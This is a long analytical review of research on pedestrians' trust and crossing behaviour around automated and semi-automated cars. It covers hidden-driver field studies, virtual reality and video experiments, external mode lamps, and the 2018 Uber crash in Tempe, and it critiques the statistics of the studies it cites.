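The experiments that Onkhar and colleagues review offer little direct support for this idea. In one by Yang, 40 people looking at pictures of a car felt more certain that it was safe to cross when the driver made eye contact than when the driver was on the phone, asleep or hidden behind blacked-out windows. This shows the value of an attentive driver, but testing the effect of mere presence would require comparing the sleeping driver with an empty seat. In another, by Furuya and colleagues, 25 of 26 people preferred a virtual human driver who looked at them to a motionless one or no driver. Nobody can injure or punish a virtual driver, so responsibility can't easily explain that preference.

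*Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* gives mixed evidence. Participants were less interested in communicating by gaze with the person in the driver's seat when the researchers described that person as more passive. This suggests that people care whether the person controls the car. But when participants had to decide whether to cross, they were keener to check for eye contact if the car was automated than if it was conventional. They may have wanted a human to vouch for the car, or to find out who was in charge.

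Vollmer's interviews fit the idea of responsibility better, since participants tended to see intention in a car's movements only when a driver was visible. The label experiments suggest that any reassurance from having a responsible human is small, because telling people that a computer was driving lowered their comfort by only half a point on a 20-point range. That test is incomplete, because participants could still imagine someone in the seat who would step in.

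### What the argument predicts

Experiments with occupied and empty seats can separate these explanations, provided the cars drive identically.

| Comparison | If lost signals matter | If a responsible person matters | If only motion matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver or empty seat, car close and slow | People feel safer with the driver | People feel safer with the driver | No difference |
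| Attentive driver or empty seat, car 30 metres away | No difference | People feel safer with the driver, if they know the other seat is empty | No difference |
| Driver looking at a phone or empty seat, car close and slow | No difference, or people feel safer with the empty seat | People feel safer with the driver | No difference |

Comparing an attentive driver with an empty seat at close range can't show whether pedestrians are responding to the loss of the driver's signals or the loss of a responsible person, because both explanations predict the same result. To separate them, researchers also need a car with someone in the driver's seat who pays no attention to the road. They need to record when pedestrians notice that a seat is empty, since a person who hasn't noticed still assumes that somebody is responsible. They should also measure feelings and crossing decisions separately, because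 a driver's nod may comfort someone who would have crossed anyway.

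## Semi-automated vehicles: a person in the seat who may not be driving

When a car approaches and the woman in the driver's seat is looking at her phone, pedestrians can't tell whether she is neglecting the road or doesn't need to watch it, because that depends on the automation level in use.

| Level in use | What the woman is doing | What is watching the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Neglecting to drive | Nothing, apart from any emergency braking |
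| 2 | Neglecting to supervise | A system that needs her to catch its mistakes |
| 3 | Something she may do until the system asks her to take over | The system |
| 4 | Riding as a passenger | The system |

Degani, Shafto and Kirlik distinguished two forms of mode confusion in research on aircraft, as Colley, Wankmüller and colleagues note in *User Gesticulation Inside an Automated Vehicle with External Communication can Cause Confusion*. A pilot may know which mode is on but expect the wrong behaviour from it, or may be wrong about the mode itself. Pedestrians can make both mistakes. A pedestrian who thinks that a robotaxi stops for everyone near the kerb knows the mode but expects the wrong behaviour, while one who takes a passenger with a phone for a careless driver is wrong about the mode.

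Colley and colleagues argue that a pedestrian needs to know only whether the vehicle is driving itself, not which of the six levels of automation is active. It would be more useful to know whether anyone in the car has to watch the road. The system steers and brakes at both level 2 and level 4, but a person in the driver's seat who is looking at a phone removes a safeguard only at level 2.

### A newspaper at the wheel

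In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues (2018) recreated this situation with a white Toyota Prius on a closed road at the edge of a Dutch university campus. In one of five versions, the man in the driver's seat drove normally. In the other four, the person in the passenger seat drove with a joystick while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands on the wheel and looked at the pedestrian, held up a newspaper, or took his hands off the wheel and looked away. When he looked away, the car had "self-driving" signs, either on the bonnet and door or on the roof.

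The 24 participants were students aged 19 to 30. Nobody had told them that the experiment involved automated vehicles. Each saw 20 approaches in random order, which covered every version of the car coming from the left and from the right, both stopping and driving past. The participant stood with their back to the road, turned round when the car was 70 metres away and walked to the kerb. They stepped forward at the first moment they would cross, and stepped back at the last moment they would. The ethics committees did not let anyone step onto the road.

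The researchers took the step back as the critical gap. The figures below are averages of their results for the two directions.

| Version of the car | Speed at the step back | Distance | Critical gap | Stress (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driven normally, attentive man | 16.1 km/h | 25.8 m | 5.6 s | 2.8 |
| Joystick, attentive man | 11.6 km/h | 23.1 m | 7.4 s | 2.4 |
| Joystick, newspaper | 11.9 km/h | 23.8 m | 7.3 s | 2.8 |
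| Joystick, signs on bonnet and door | 11.9 km/h | 23.5 m | 7.6 s | 2.8 |
| Joystick, sign on roof | 12.3 km/h | 23.9 m | 7.1 s | 2.5 |

Participants wanted a gap of 7.3 seconds in front of the newspaper reader and 5.6 seconds in front of the ordinary driver. This difference is not clear evidence of strong distrust of automation, because they wanted just as long a gap when the joystick moved the car and the man was attentive (second row). The joystick was hard to control, so the car approached more slowly, and participants stepped back at about the same distance whatever the speed, which made the gap longer in seconds. Critical gaps did not differ significantly among the four joystick versions, and stress did not differ significantly among all five versions.

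The experiment could still have missed a fairly large effect. The critical gaps had a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. If people's gaps in the two versions correlate at about 0.5, a comparison with 24 people can reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 seconds or more, and an effect half that size would matter on a busy street.

In the questionnaire afterwards, participants reported a much stronger influence. Of the 20 who had noticed the newspaper before deciding, 19 said it had affected their decision. Six said they had stepped back earlier, and five said they had hesitated more or taken more care. One man had let the car come closer because he assumed it was driving itself and would always yield. Of the 20 who noticed the signs, 14 said the signs had influenced them. Seven of them felt less safe, more doubtful or more careful, and three thought the car would stop for them.

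Some of these influences have opposite effects and would partly cancel out in an average. The wording of the questionnaire probably also contributed, since it drew attention to the newspaper and the signs before asking about their effect. When the researchers asked an open question after each approach, participants mostly mentioned speed (240 of 736 answers) and distance (204). In the approaches with a newspaper, 33 of 141 answers mentioned it.

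Poor visibility may also explain these results. Participants stepped back when the car was about 24 metres away. At that distance, most viewers of AlAdawy and colleagues' photographs could not see whether there was a driver. A newspaper is easier to see than a face, but some participants may have decided before they noticed it. They also stepped back before the car had shown whether it would stop, so the results provide little evidence about how pedestrians respond to a car that is creeping towards a crossing or already standing at it.

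The deception worked on about half the participants. Of the 20 whose answers the researchers could use, nine thought a person had driven normally throughout, eight thought the car had sometimes driven itself, one thought it always had, and two were unsure. Those nine presumably took the man with the newspaper for a reckless driver, and they apparently saw no reason to wait for a longer gap. However, the researchers asked about belief only once, at the end, so they can't match the answers to particular approaches.

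### A wave from someone who is not driving

An occupant's behaviour matters more when pedestrians are closer to the car. Colley and colleagues filmed a car that approached at about 30 km/h and stopped, with its real driver hidden under a seat costume. They showed the videos online to 59 Americans, of whom 32 saw a man in what looked like the driver's seat and 27 saw him in the seat beside it. He waved, raised his hand as if to say stop, or did neither. A display on the front of the car showed "Stopping", "Cross" or nothing. Every participant first read that the car steered, braked and accelerated by itself and that its passengers could do whatever they liked.

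| What the person in the car did | Would cross while the car approached | Would cross after it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 93% |
| Waved | 40% | 98% |
| Made a stop gesture | 22% | 77% |

The gestures had nothing to do with the car's behaviour, and participants had enough information to work that out. Yet in almost a quarter of the answers, participants refused to cross in front of a stationary car, apparently because a passenger had held up his hand. The paper also reports an odds ratio of 33.7 for the wave and describes this as making a crossing 33.7 times as probable. That can't be right, because about a quarter of people would cross without any gesture. The raw percentages are a better guide to the size of the effect.

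Participants also rated who was in control, from 1 (the person) to 7 (the vehicle). The mean was 5.10 without a gesture and 4.23 with a wave. They used a similar scale to rate whether they had based their decision on the person or the display, and the mean fell from 5.34 without a gesture to 3.14 with a wave, closer to the person. They rated the person as having more control when he was in the driver's seat, and his stop gesture discouraged them from crossing more when he sat there. His seat alone hardly affected their decisions, since 30% would cross during the approach whichever seat he was in.

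The passenger's wave is more worrying than his stop gesture. Participants reported high confusion after the stop gesture, but after a wave they said his actions and intentions were clear, while attributing more control to him than he had. Researchers who measure mode confusion only by asking people whether they are confused will miss this kind of error.

A wave can also be useful if it comes from a supervising driver who will brake when the system doesn't. But a pedestrian at the kerb can't tell it from the wave of a level 4 passenger who is greeting a friend or playing a virtual reality game.

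### When people look for the occupant's eyes

People do give the occupant less weight when they know that he isn't driving. The 462 pedestrians in *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle*, French speakers aged 18 to 90, imagined standing at a crossing without lights as a car approached. Each read four descriptions with pictures:

1. A person drives an ordinary car.
2. A person drives an automated car with the system off.
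3. The system drives while the person watches the road.
4. The system drives while the person looks elsewhere.

For each, they rated, from never to always, how often they would seek eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, and how often they would make sure the driver had looked at them before they crossed.

Both ratings were lowest when the person was looking elsewhere, which is unsurprising because there is no gaze to meet. The ratings for the person who watches the road without driving are more informative. He could return a look as well as a driver could, yet pedestrians would still seek eye contact with him less often. Among 279 cyclists who answered the same questions, only those aged 46 to 80 made this distinction, and only for the decision to cross.

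The finding that pedestrians wanted slightly more to check for eye contact with an automated car came from comparing the first two descriptions. A person drives in both, and the only differences were the car's ability to drive itself and the sensor on its roof.

The French pedestrians said they would rely less on an occupant who wasn't driving, but the Americans who watched the videos reacted to his gestures anyway. The French were asked about a cue they would look for, while the Americans saw a gesture without having looked for it. It is much easier to decide in advance to ignore a passenger than to step out in front of his raised hand. The French study also didn't measure trust or crossing, and it told participants the vehicle's driving mode, which a pedestrian on the street doesn't know.

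### Showing the mode on the outside

Carmakers could use a lamp or sign to show when the system is driving. Joisten, Alexandi and colleagues (2020), in *Displaying Vehicle Driving Mode*, tested such a display in a field experiment with a hidden driver. Their 28 participants encountered a vehicle whose display marked it as driverless or human-operated. Neither the critical gap nor perceived safety differed significantly between the two conditions. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect like the one Gill and colleagues found when they told viewers that a car drove itself.

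In *Effects of Mode Distinction, User Visibility, and Vehicle Appearance on Mode Confusion*, Colley, Hummler and Rukzio showed a separate group of 59 Americans 12 animated videos of a car slowing down with "STOPPING" displayed on its front. The videos differed in the car shown (an ordinary estate, the same estate with a conspicuous sensor, or a futuristic model based on a Mercedes-Benz concept car), whether a turquoise lamp at the top of the windscreen was on, and whether the windscreen was clear or opaque. When the windscreen was clear, the occupant could be seen making a hand movement that looked like a warning to stop.

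The lamp slightly raised trust, from 3.46 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, and the clarity of what the vehicle was doing, from 5.47 to 5.66 on a seven-point scale. Participants also correctly attributed more of the control to the vehicle. However, none of the lamp, the windscreen or the car's appearance significantly changed how much the passenger's behaviour confused people. The researchers' conclusion that the lamp is the best way to reduce mode confusion therefore depends on the indirect measures.

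Their data on crossing contradict each other. In the statistical model, the lamp raised the odds that people would cross, significantly so once the car had stopped. In the table of raw answers, fewer people would cross with the lamp than without it, during the approach (30% against 37%) and after the stop (92% against 95%). Two labels may be swapped, but the data as published are not evidence that the lamp makes people more willing to cross.

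When an opaque windscreen hid the passenger, participants understood the passenger's actions less well, rated identical driving as more dangerous (2.78 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale), and were less willing to cross as the car slowed. One participant found it disconcerting not to see the person, but expected that seeing an inattentive person would be disconcerting too. The car's futuristic body did not significantly affect willingness to cross, whereas Dey and colleagues had found people more hesitant in front of their odd-looking Twizy.

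Colley and colleagues also describe an experiment by Faas, Stange and Baumann in which a car had a status lamp and either an attentive driver, a distracted driver or a tinted windscreen. With the lamp on, the driver's state did not significantly affect how people rated the encounter, and their crossing start times did not differ significantly. In another study by Faas and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants wanted to know whether a vehicle was driving itself. People evidently like having this information, but there is little sign yet that it changes when they cross.

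Turquoise suits such lamps because it is highly visible and has no other meaning in traffic. But because drivers and pedestrians don't already associate it with anything, they need an explanation to know what it means. Colley and colleagues explained the lamp before every video. They cite research by Hensch and colleagues in which people who were given no explanation took the lights for a warning or thought the car was an emergency vehicle.

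In 2019, SAE International published J3134, a voluntary recommended practice for marker lamps. Whether a car may show such a light depends on road-traffic law. Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that California and Nevada would allow turquoise lamps on cars with Drive Pilot, its level 3 system, which it has since dropped.

The SAE practice covers systems at level 3 and above. This is a sensible cutoff, because a lamp that also came on at level 2 would wrongly suggest that the person in the driver's seat may look at a phone. If only levels 3 to 5 have a lamp, a pedestrian who sees one lit can tell that nobody in the car has to be watching at that moment. A car without a lamp, whether at level 0 or level 2, should have someone watching, but nothing on the outside of the car shows whether that person is watching.

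### What an occupied seat proves

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, and a safety operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

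| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises an emergency but does not brake hard |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer |

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h, so it covered roughly 100 metres while the operator looked down. The system kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also prevented it from braking hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to brake. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

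The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that she had been watching a video. The NTSB also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency, and the state for weak oversight of testing. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months earlier. The agency also counted Herzberg's crossing, outside a crosswalk and under the influence of drugs, as a contributing factor.

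The operator looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and the company's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. A supervisor has little reason to keep watching a system that almost always works, which is why the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency.

Someone might expect a car with two watchers, the system and a person, to be safer than a car with one. How much safer depends on how often the person looks away. Suppose the system misses a pedestrian with probability $s$, and the person looks away for a fraction $a$ of the time and otherwise misses the pedestrian with probability $h$. If the lapses are independent, the chance that both fail is

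$$s\,\bigl(a + (1-a)\,h\bigr)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $s$ and $h$ are both one in a thousand. If the person never looks away, the system and the person both fail in one encounter in a million. If the person looks away 34% of the time, as the Uber operator did, both fail in about one in 2,900. The supervisor then makes the car about three times as safe as the system alone, although the pedestrian might have expected it to be a thousand times as safe.

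Even an attentive supervisor has little time. The 30 km/h car in the example should begin to brake about 16 metres from the crossing, and a supervisor who expects this notices the failure only when the braking doesn't come. If she takes one second to react, she can still stop before the crossing by braking at about 4.8 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible. If she takes a second and a half, she would need more than 11 metres per second squared, which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres.

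Turning on the automated system may also disable some of the car's other protections. The Volvo had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, but it could not run alongside Uber's system, so it switched off whenever Uber's was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the emergency braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Herzberg might therefore have survived if the car had been in manual mode, even with the same distracted woman in the seat.

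The case also weakens the idea that a human occupant reassures pedestrians because someone is responsible. The operator was responsible, but the prospect of punishment did not make her watch the road. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Nothing in the investigation shows what Herzberg believed about the car. She looked over her shoulder towards it about a second before the impact, but it was night and she probably couldn't see into it. Her death is therefore not evidence about pedestrians' trust. However, this one crash is enough to show that a pedestrian who sees someone in the driver's seat can't conclude that anyone is supervising the car.

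### Three levels in one experiment

Researchers would have to show the same people manually driven, semi-automated and fully automated vehicles to learn whether pedestrians trust semi-automated vehicles more or less than the other two. A search found no study that did this. Dey et al., Gill et al. and Joisten et al. each compared two modes. The experiment by Dommes et al. and the 2022 questionnaire on risky crossings, both reviewed in *Wait or cross?*, also compared automated vehicles with human-driven ones.

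The four descriptions given to the French pedestrians come closest. The first two correspond to manual driving, the third resembles level 2, and the fourth could be level 3 or 4. But every car had someone in the driver's seat, and pedestrians who want less eye contact do not necessarily trust the car less. A pedestrian may stop looking for the driver's eyes because she trusts the software, or because she trusts neither the software nor the driver and will wait for the car to pass.

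Trust in semi-automated vehicles may not lie halfway between trust in the other two types. Pedestrians might trust them most, because a person can correct the software. They might trust them least, because they suspect that the software needs help and that the person has stopped paying attention. Or they might treat them like ordinary cars, because they look the same. Existing results can't rule out any of these possibilities, since even the people who read Gill and colleagues' labels could imagine a supervising driver, an idle one or nobody at all.

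Researchers could settle part of this by reusing clips like those from Vancouver with three labels: a person is driving, the car is driving while a person supervises, and the car is driving and needs no supervision. Viewers would see the same movement and the same dark windscreen under each label. The effects are likely to be small, so the study would need about a thousand people, as in British Columbia, rather than the 24 or 28 in the field experiments. A second version could show the occupant watching the road or looking at a phone. If the labels work as intended, the phone should lower trust sharply under the first two and hardly at all under the third. If it lowers trust equally under all three, people are reacting to the sight of an inattentive person, regardless of the label.

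## Whether an empty driver seat makes pedestrians feel less safe

An empty driver's seat makes it clear that no one is sitting there driving, but it can unsettle only pedestrians who notice it. In 2015, researchers in California studying this effect could not use a real driverless car because state rules required a human operator behind the wheel, so they hid the driver.

### Hidden drivers on real streets

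For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) dressed a man as a car seat. He looked out through thin black fabric in the headrest and steered an electric Volkswagen with his hands on the bottom of the wheel. The researchers fitted the car with a roof sensor, cameras and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". For three days he drove it at two places on the Stanford campus, a car park exit where cars have to stop for people on the pavement and a roundabout busy with cyclists. Cameras recorded 67 people, 49 of them at the exit, and interviewers spoke to 30.

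Twenty-four of the 30 had noticed that nobody was in the driver's seat, four were unsure and two had not noticed. Twenty-six thought the car was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly tried to avoid walking in front of it. This happened on the second day, when the hidden driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly pulled forward again just as people were about to cross. Both looked for a driver who could clear up the confusion.

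The interviews show more unease than the films do. Some people said they had not felt very comfortable or had kept an eye on the car while crossing. One thought that crossing had been riskier than it seemed at the time because nobody was at the wheel, but added that a car with only sensors makes no human errors. Another was annoyed that the car crept forward, but would have been much more annoyed with a human driver for doing the same. Twelve of the 13 people who described the driving style used favourable words such as "safe" or "smooth".

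Rothenbücher and colleagues did not film an ordinary car at the same spots, so nobody knows how many people would have walked around one. Two people out of 67 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to about 10%. Because the interviews came after the crossing, they can't show whether people noticed the empty seat before they stepped out or halfway across.

In *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), University of Nottingham researchers repeated the method with a Nissan Leaf, this time with a second researcher visible on the back seat, like a robotaxi passenger. The route had three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. The car kept to the campus limit of 20 mph (32 km/h), braked gently and gave way to everyone. For most of the trial it carried one of three external displays. Of the 520 pedestrians filmed, four crossed behind the car, and more than 80% kept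 their pace. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 37 trusted the car to stop.

In *Ghost Busting*, a short early report, Large, Hallewell and colleagues wrote that over 80% of respondents believed the car was driving itself. In their full article, 33 of the 64 respondents believed this, 20 were unsure and 11 did not believe it. The early figure therefore seems to count the unsure as believers, though only about half of the respondents were convinced. The researchers think that most of the disbelievers were students who had walked up to the car and seen the disguised driver's arms.

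The pedestrians' gestures also make it unclear whether they thought the car had a driver. Forty-seven of the 520 appeared to thank the car or its driver. When the car had no display, 9 of 99 people (about 9%) gestured in some way, compared with 6% in Lee and colleagues' count on ordinary streets in three European cities and 17% in Uttley and colleagues' count in a Leeds car park. Some of the pedestrians near this car may have waved out of habit, some at the researcher on the back seat, and some at a driver they assumed was there.

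Whether pedestrians cross in front of the car is a crude measure of how safe they feel. Nearly everyone walks in front of a car that has stopped at a zebra crossing, whoever is driving. At three of the four Nottingham crossing points, pedestrians had to leave a zebra crossing to walk behind the car.

### The Netherlands, Mexico and Sweden

Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, ran a hidden-driver study with 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians behaved differently around an apparently driverless car than around a normal one. The clearest difference was in how long they looked at the car. Groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than lone pedestrians did, but at the normal car for less time. Friends probably point out a strange car to each other, so the longer looks may reflect curiosity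 as much as fear.

The team also showed videos of hidden-driver cars to 101 people online. They were less likely than people on the street to believe the cars were automated, and noticing the missing driver was the only significant predictor of that belief. Noticing an empty driver seat therefore seems to convince people that a car is automated more than anything else about the car does.

An earlier study, *¡Vamos!* (2018), compared how 113 pedestrians in Mexico City and 81 in Colima, a smaller city, reacted to a car whose driver seat looked empty. People in Mexico City kept their pace and more often crossed in front of the car, while people in Colima more often stopped in front of it. The empty seat may not explain this difference, since people in Colima may also stop more often for ordinary cars.

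The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* has stronger anecdotes from the same line of research. In some places people crossed much more slowly when they suspected the car was automated, and a pedestrian in the Netherlands called it "creepy" and described trying to run away. These reactions are real, but they are weak evidence of how common fear is because journalists pick vivid examples.

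For *AVIP*, their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Lagström and Malmsten Lundgren (2016) investigated how pedestrians and drivers communicate and developed a display for the outside of a vehicle. In a 2017 paper they wrote with others, people said they were less willing to cross in front of a driverless vehicle, according to Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2021) in *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?* Such self-reports can be misleading, though. In the Dutch Prius experiment, people reported strong effects on their decisions, but their critical gaps hardly changed.

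### Twenty people, 108 trials each

The most careful test of an empty driver seat took place in virtual reality. Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues described it in a 2019 conference paper, *Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, and Nuñez Velasco and colleagues described it again in a 2021 journal article.

The 20 participants were British, aged 18 to 33, and 15 of them were students. Each wore a headset and stood beside a virtual one-lane, one-way street. A white car passed, and a blue car followed 3.5 or 5.5 seconds behind it at 30 km/h. The blue car carried a man looking ahead, a man looking at his phone, or nobody. In half the trials it slowed and stopped 2.5 metres short of the participant's path, and in the other half it drove on. Participants physically walked across if they felt safe. The researchers removed the cars' windows so that reflections could not hide the driver.

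A full session had 108 trials, nine for each of the 12 combinations of the three drivers, two gaps and two kinds of approach. Equipment failure cut two people's sessions to 72 trials. After the last trial, participants looked at pictures of the three versions of the car and rated from 1 to 7 how much control they would have over the crossing and how safe it would be.

| | Attentive driver | Driver on his phone | Nobody |
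|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, all trials | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| Crossed, car did not yield | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| Mean time to start crossing | 0.88 s | 0.87 s | 0.82 s |
| Control (7 = most) | 5.61 | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Safety (7 = safest) | 5.69 | 3.02 | 3.98 |

Everyone crossed whenever the blue car yielded, so the first row, which covers half of the trials, could not reveal a difference. The trials in the second row could have revealed an effect of the driver, but they showed none. There were about 348 of these trials for each version of the car, so the margin of error on a difference between two versions is roughly 7 percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect but not a small one.

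In contrast, shortening the gap from 5.5 to 3.5 seconds had a large effect, multiplying the odds of crossing by 0.08. If the average crossing rate is 70%, about nine in ten people would cross at the longer gap and half at the shorter one.

The driver on his phone had a tiny effect on when people set off. According to the journal article's abstract, people set off sooner in front of him, but according to its results section, they set off later. Both are true, but of different trials: in the statistical model, people set off 0.07 seconds later than with an attentive driver if the car yielded, and about 0.03 seconds earlier if it did not.

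The ratings differed, but the published tests make the differences look more certain than they are. Twenty people rating three pictures produce 60 ratings, but the tests are based on 522, the number one would get by counting each person's ratings nine times, or six times for the two people with shorter sessions. With 20 raters, the safety difference between the attentive driver and the empty seat (1.71 points) is still nearly four times its standard error, even without accounting for the same people having rated both pictures. The difference in control (0.58 points) is only 1.3 times its standard error. So people did feel less safe about the empty car, but the evidence that they felt less in control is weak.

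Pedestrians gave higher safety ratings when the driver was watching the road, but they rated a driver using a phone about one point lower than an empty seat. With so few participants, that difference is on the edge of statistical significance, though it suggests that pedestrians were not reassured simply by having someone responsible in the car.

Only 12 of the 20 participants felt they had been dealing with automated vehicles, although a third of the blue cars had been empty. The other eight may have taken the missing driver for a flaw in the simulation. According to the journal article's text, the 12 crossed more often than the eight, but the odds ratio in its table (0.58) means they crossed less often. The 12 also set off 0.24 seconds later. Because this compares two small groups of different people, the results might reflect differences between them that are unrelated to automation.

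### The smaller safety margin

*In a Simulation, Pedestrians Crossing the Road in Front of an Automated* (2022), a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation, reports in its headline that pedestrians had a smaller safety margin, the time between the pedestrian reaching the far side and the car passing behind them, when the car had no driver. This would mean that an empty seat makes people less careful even though they feel less safe, which would be worrying.

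The conference paper has no finding on safety margins because it covers only whether people crossed, when they started and how long they took. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues added the safety margin as a fourth measure in the journal article. The results agree on the measures that appear in both versions.

In the journal article, the margin was 0.08 seconds lower with an empty seat than with an attentive driver (p = 0.03). A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 67 centimetres in that time. There are several reasons to treat this result with caution.

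In the trials where the car did not yield, the only ones where it could have hit anybody, the difference was 0.01 seconds (p = 0.88). The effect in the full data must therefore come mainly from the trials in which the car was braking to a stop, when a slightly smaller margin is harmless. However, the estimate for the non-yielding trials is imprecise and does not rule out a real difference of 0.08 seconds.

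Chance is also a plausible explanation. The study compared two versions of the car (empty, and with the distracted man) against the attentive driver on four measures, making eight comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, at least one will reach p < 0.05 by chance about a third of the time.

The way the model works matters most. It estimates the effect of the empty seat while holding people's ratings of control and safety constant. But the ratings themselves fell when the seat was empty, so this estimate leaves out whatever the empty seat does by making people feel less safe. To get the whole effect, one has to add that part back. The control rating fell by 0.58 points, and each point went with a margin 0.04 seconds smaller. The safety rating fell by 1.71 points, and each point went with a margin 0.02 seconds smaller. Lower ratings therefore meant larger margins, and the total is roughly

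$$-0.08 + (0.58 \times 0.04) + (1.71 \times 0.02) \approx -0.02 \text{ seconds}$$

At 30 km/h that is about 20 centimetres. The same calculation for the crossing-decision model gives an odds ratio of about 1.01, which fits the identical 70% in the raw data.

The headline of the Department of Transportation's summary reports the experiment's weakest result, and the summary does not give the size of that effect. The summary's list of findings mentions the safety margin only for the shorter gap, which greatly reduced the margin (by 1.4 seconds when the car kept going).

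### Sixty people at a screen

*Not all explicit cues help communicate* included the same contrast in a larger video experiment, in which two of the five versions of the car differed only in whether a driver was visible. The experiment had 61 participants aged 18 to 27, one of whom dropped out because of a software fault. They sat in front of an eye tracker and watched a car approach at 50 km/h on a two-lane road without a crossing. The car either kept its speed or braked and stopped four metres away. Participants pressed a key when they would start to cross, then rated from 1 to 9 how clear the vehicle's message had been.

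When the car yielded, people pressed the key after an average of 8.61 seconds with a driver and 8.62 seconds without one, with an error on the difference of about a quarter of a second either way. Clarity ratings did not differ significantly (7.47 with a driver and 7.22 without). When the car drove on, the times were almost the same (7.51 and 7.49 seconds), as were the clarity ratings (5.83 and 5.74).

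The timing of the videos explains part of this. The yielding car stopped after eight seconds, and the average participant waited until about 0.6 seconds after that. The car that didn't yield passed after 5.8 seconds, and participants let it go by first in 92% of those trials. Someone who waits until the car has stopped or gone doesn't need to see a driver. The experiment was therefore a fair test of how cautious pedestrians respond, but it provides little evidence about people who want to cross while the car is still slowing.

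Afterwards, 41% of participants called the presence of a driver important for their decisions and 28% called it unimportant. Its mean rating was 3.22 out of 5, the lowest of any cue on the questionnaire and below the radar on the roof (3.50). Asked about automated vehicles in general, 45% said they would feel safe crossing in front of one, 38% were neutral and 17% disagreed. Even so, removing the driver did not measurably delay them.

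The driver in the videos sat motionless, so the experiment, like the one in Leeds with virtual men, tested the effect of a driver's presence but not of losing signals such as nods and head turns.

### Why people feel less safe but cross anyway

One explanation is that pedestrians respond to how the car moves rather than to whether it has a driver. This fits their behaviour in virtual reality, where two seconds of extra gap changed crossing by about 40 percentage points and the presence of a driver made no difference. It also fits the exception at Stanford, where the only two people who clearly avoided the car did so on the day it stopped and then lurched forward, and looked for a driver to resolve their confusion. A driver is useful when the car's movement is confusing, but in most experiments the car either clearly stops or clearly doesn't.

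The idea that a car's movement tells pedestrians what they need to know accounts less well for their feelings, because it implies that the empty seat should not bother them afterwards either. But the virtual reality ratings were of still pictures that differed only in the driver, so participants had nothing else to base their answers on. Ratings of moving cars differ much less. Clarity in the video experiment fell by a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale, and Vollmer found no significant difference in trust between cars with and without a visible driver in the virtual Munich junction. This evidence is only suggestive, because clarity and trust are not the same as perceived safety. Some people at Stanford also felt uneasy after a real encounter with a moving car, although the interviewers had asked about the missing driver and the researchers do not say how many people felt this way.

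Another explanation is that pedestrians rarely see whether anyone is in the driver's seat. This must matter on real streets, where most people can make out little through a windscreen. If only half of pedestrians notice the empty seat, as the Nottingham survey may suggest, an effect of 0.2 seconds among those who do would average 0.1 seconds across all pedestrians. But this can't explain the zero effects in the laboratory, where people did see the driver. All 20 participants in virtual reality could name the versions they had met.

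Nuñez Velasco and colleagues also measured when the driver came into view. In a separate task, participants pressed a button as soon as they saw a driver, on average at 34.2 metres (range 10.3 to 75.3). When the white car had passed, the blue car was 29 metres away if the gap was short and 46 metres away if it was long, so most participants could see into the car at the moment of decision only when the gap was short. If they had been using the driver as a cue, his presence should have made more difference at the short gap, but the researchers found no sign of that. Since the cars had no glass and participants were searching for a driver, pedestrians on a street would probably have to be closer than 34 metres to see one.

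In the video experiment, people also looked longer at the windscreen of a yielding car when a driver was behind it, but they pressed the key at the same time as they did for the empty car.

The remaining explanation is that the samples are too small and too young. The objection to their size is only partly right, because twenty people were enough to detect a large drop in perceived safety and about 2,000 trials were enough to rule out a large change in crossing. The experiments could still have missed a change of a few percentage points or a tenth of a second, though a delay that short would matter little to one pedestrian.

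A much better objection is that the participants were too young. Nobody in the virtual street was over 33, and nobody in front of the screen was over 27. Both outdoor studies for which we know how many people noticed took place on university campuses. Two thirds of the Nottingham respondents were between 18 and 24, and only two were over 64. Young adults walk fast and can jump out of the way, so they can ignore a doubt that would stop an older person. Dommes and colleagues found that older and younger adults reacted quite differently to traffic with recognisable automated cars, and there is no reason to assume they would react alike to an empty seat.

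Repetition may also have dulled the effect. Each participant in virtual reality met about 36 empty cars during the session, none of which behaved any worse than the others. Someone meeting an empty car for the first time has no such experience. Averages over 108 trials therefore describe people who have got used to empty cars within an hour, and researchers would need to look at the first few trials to find out how people react before they get used to them.

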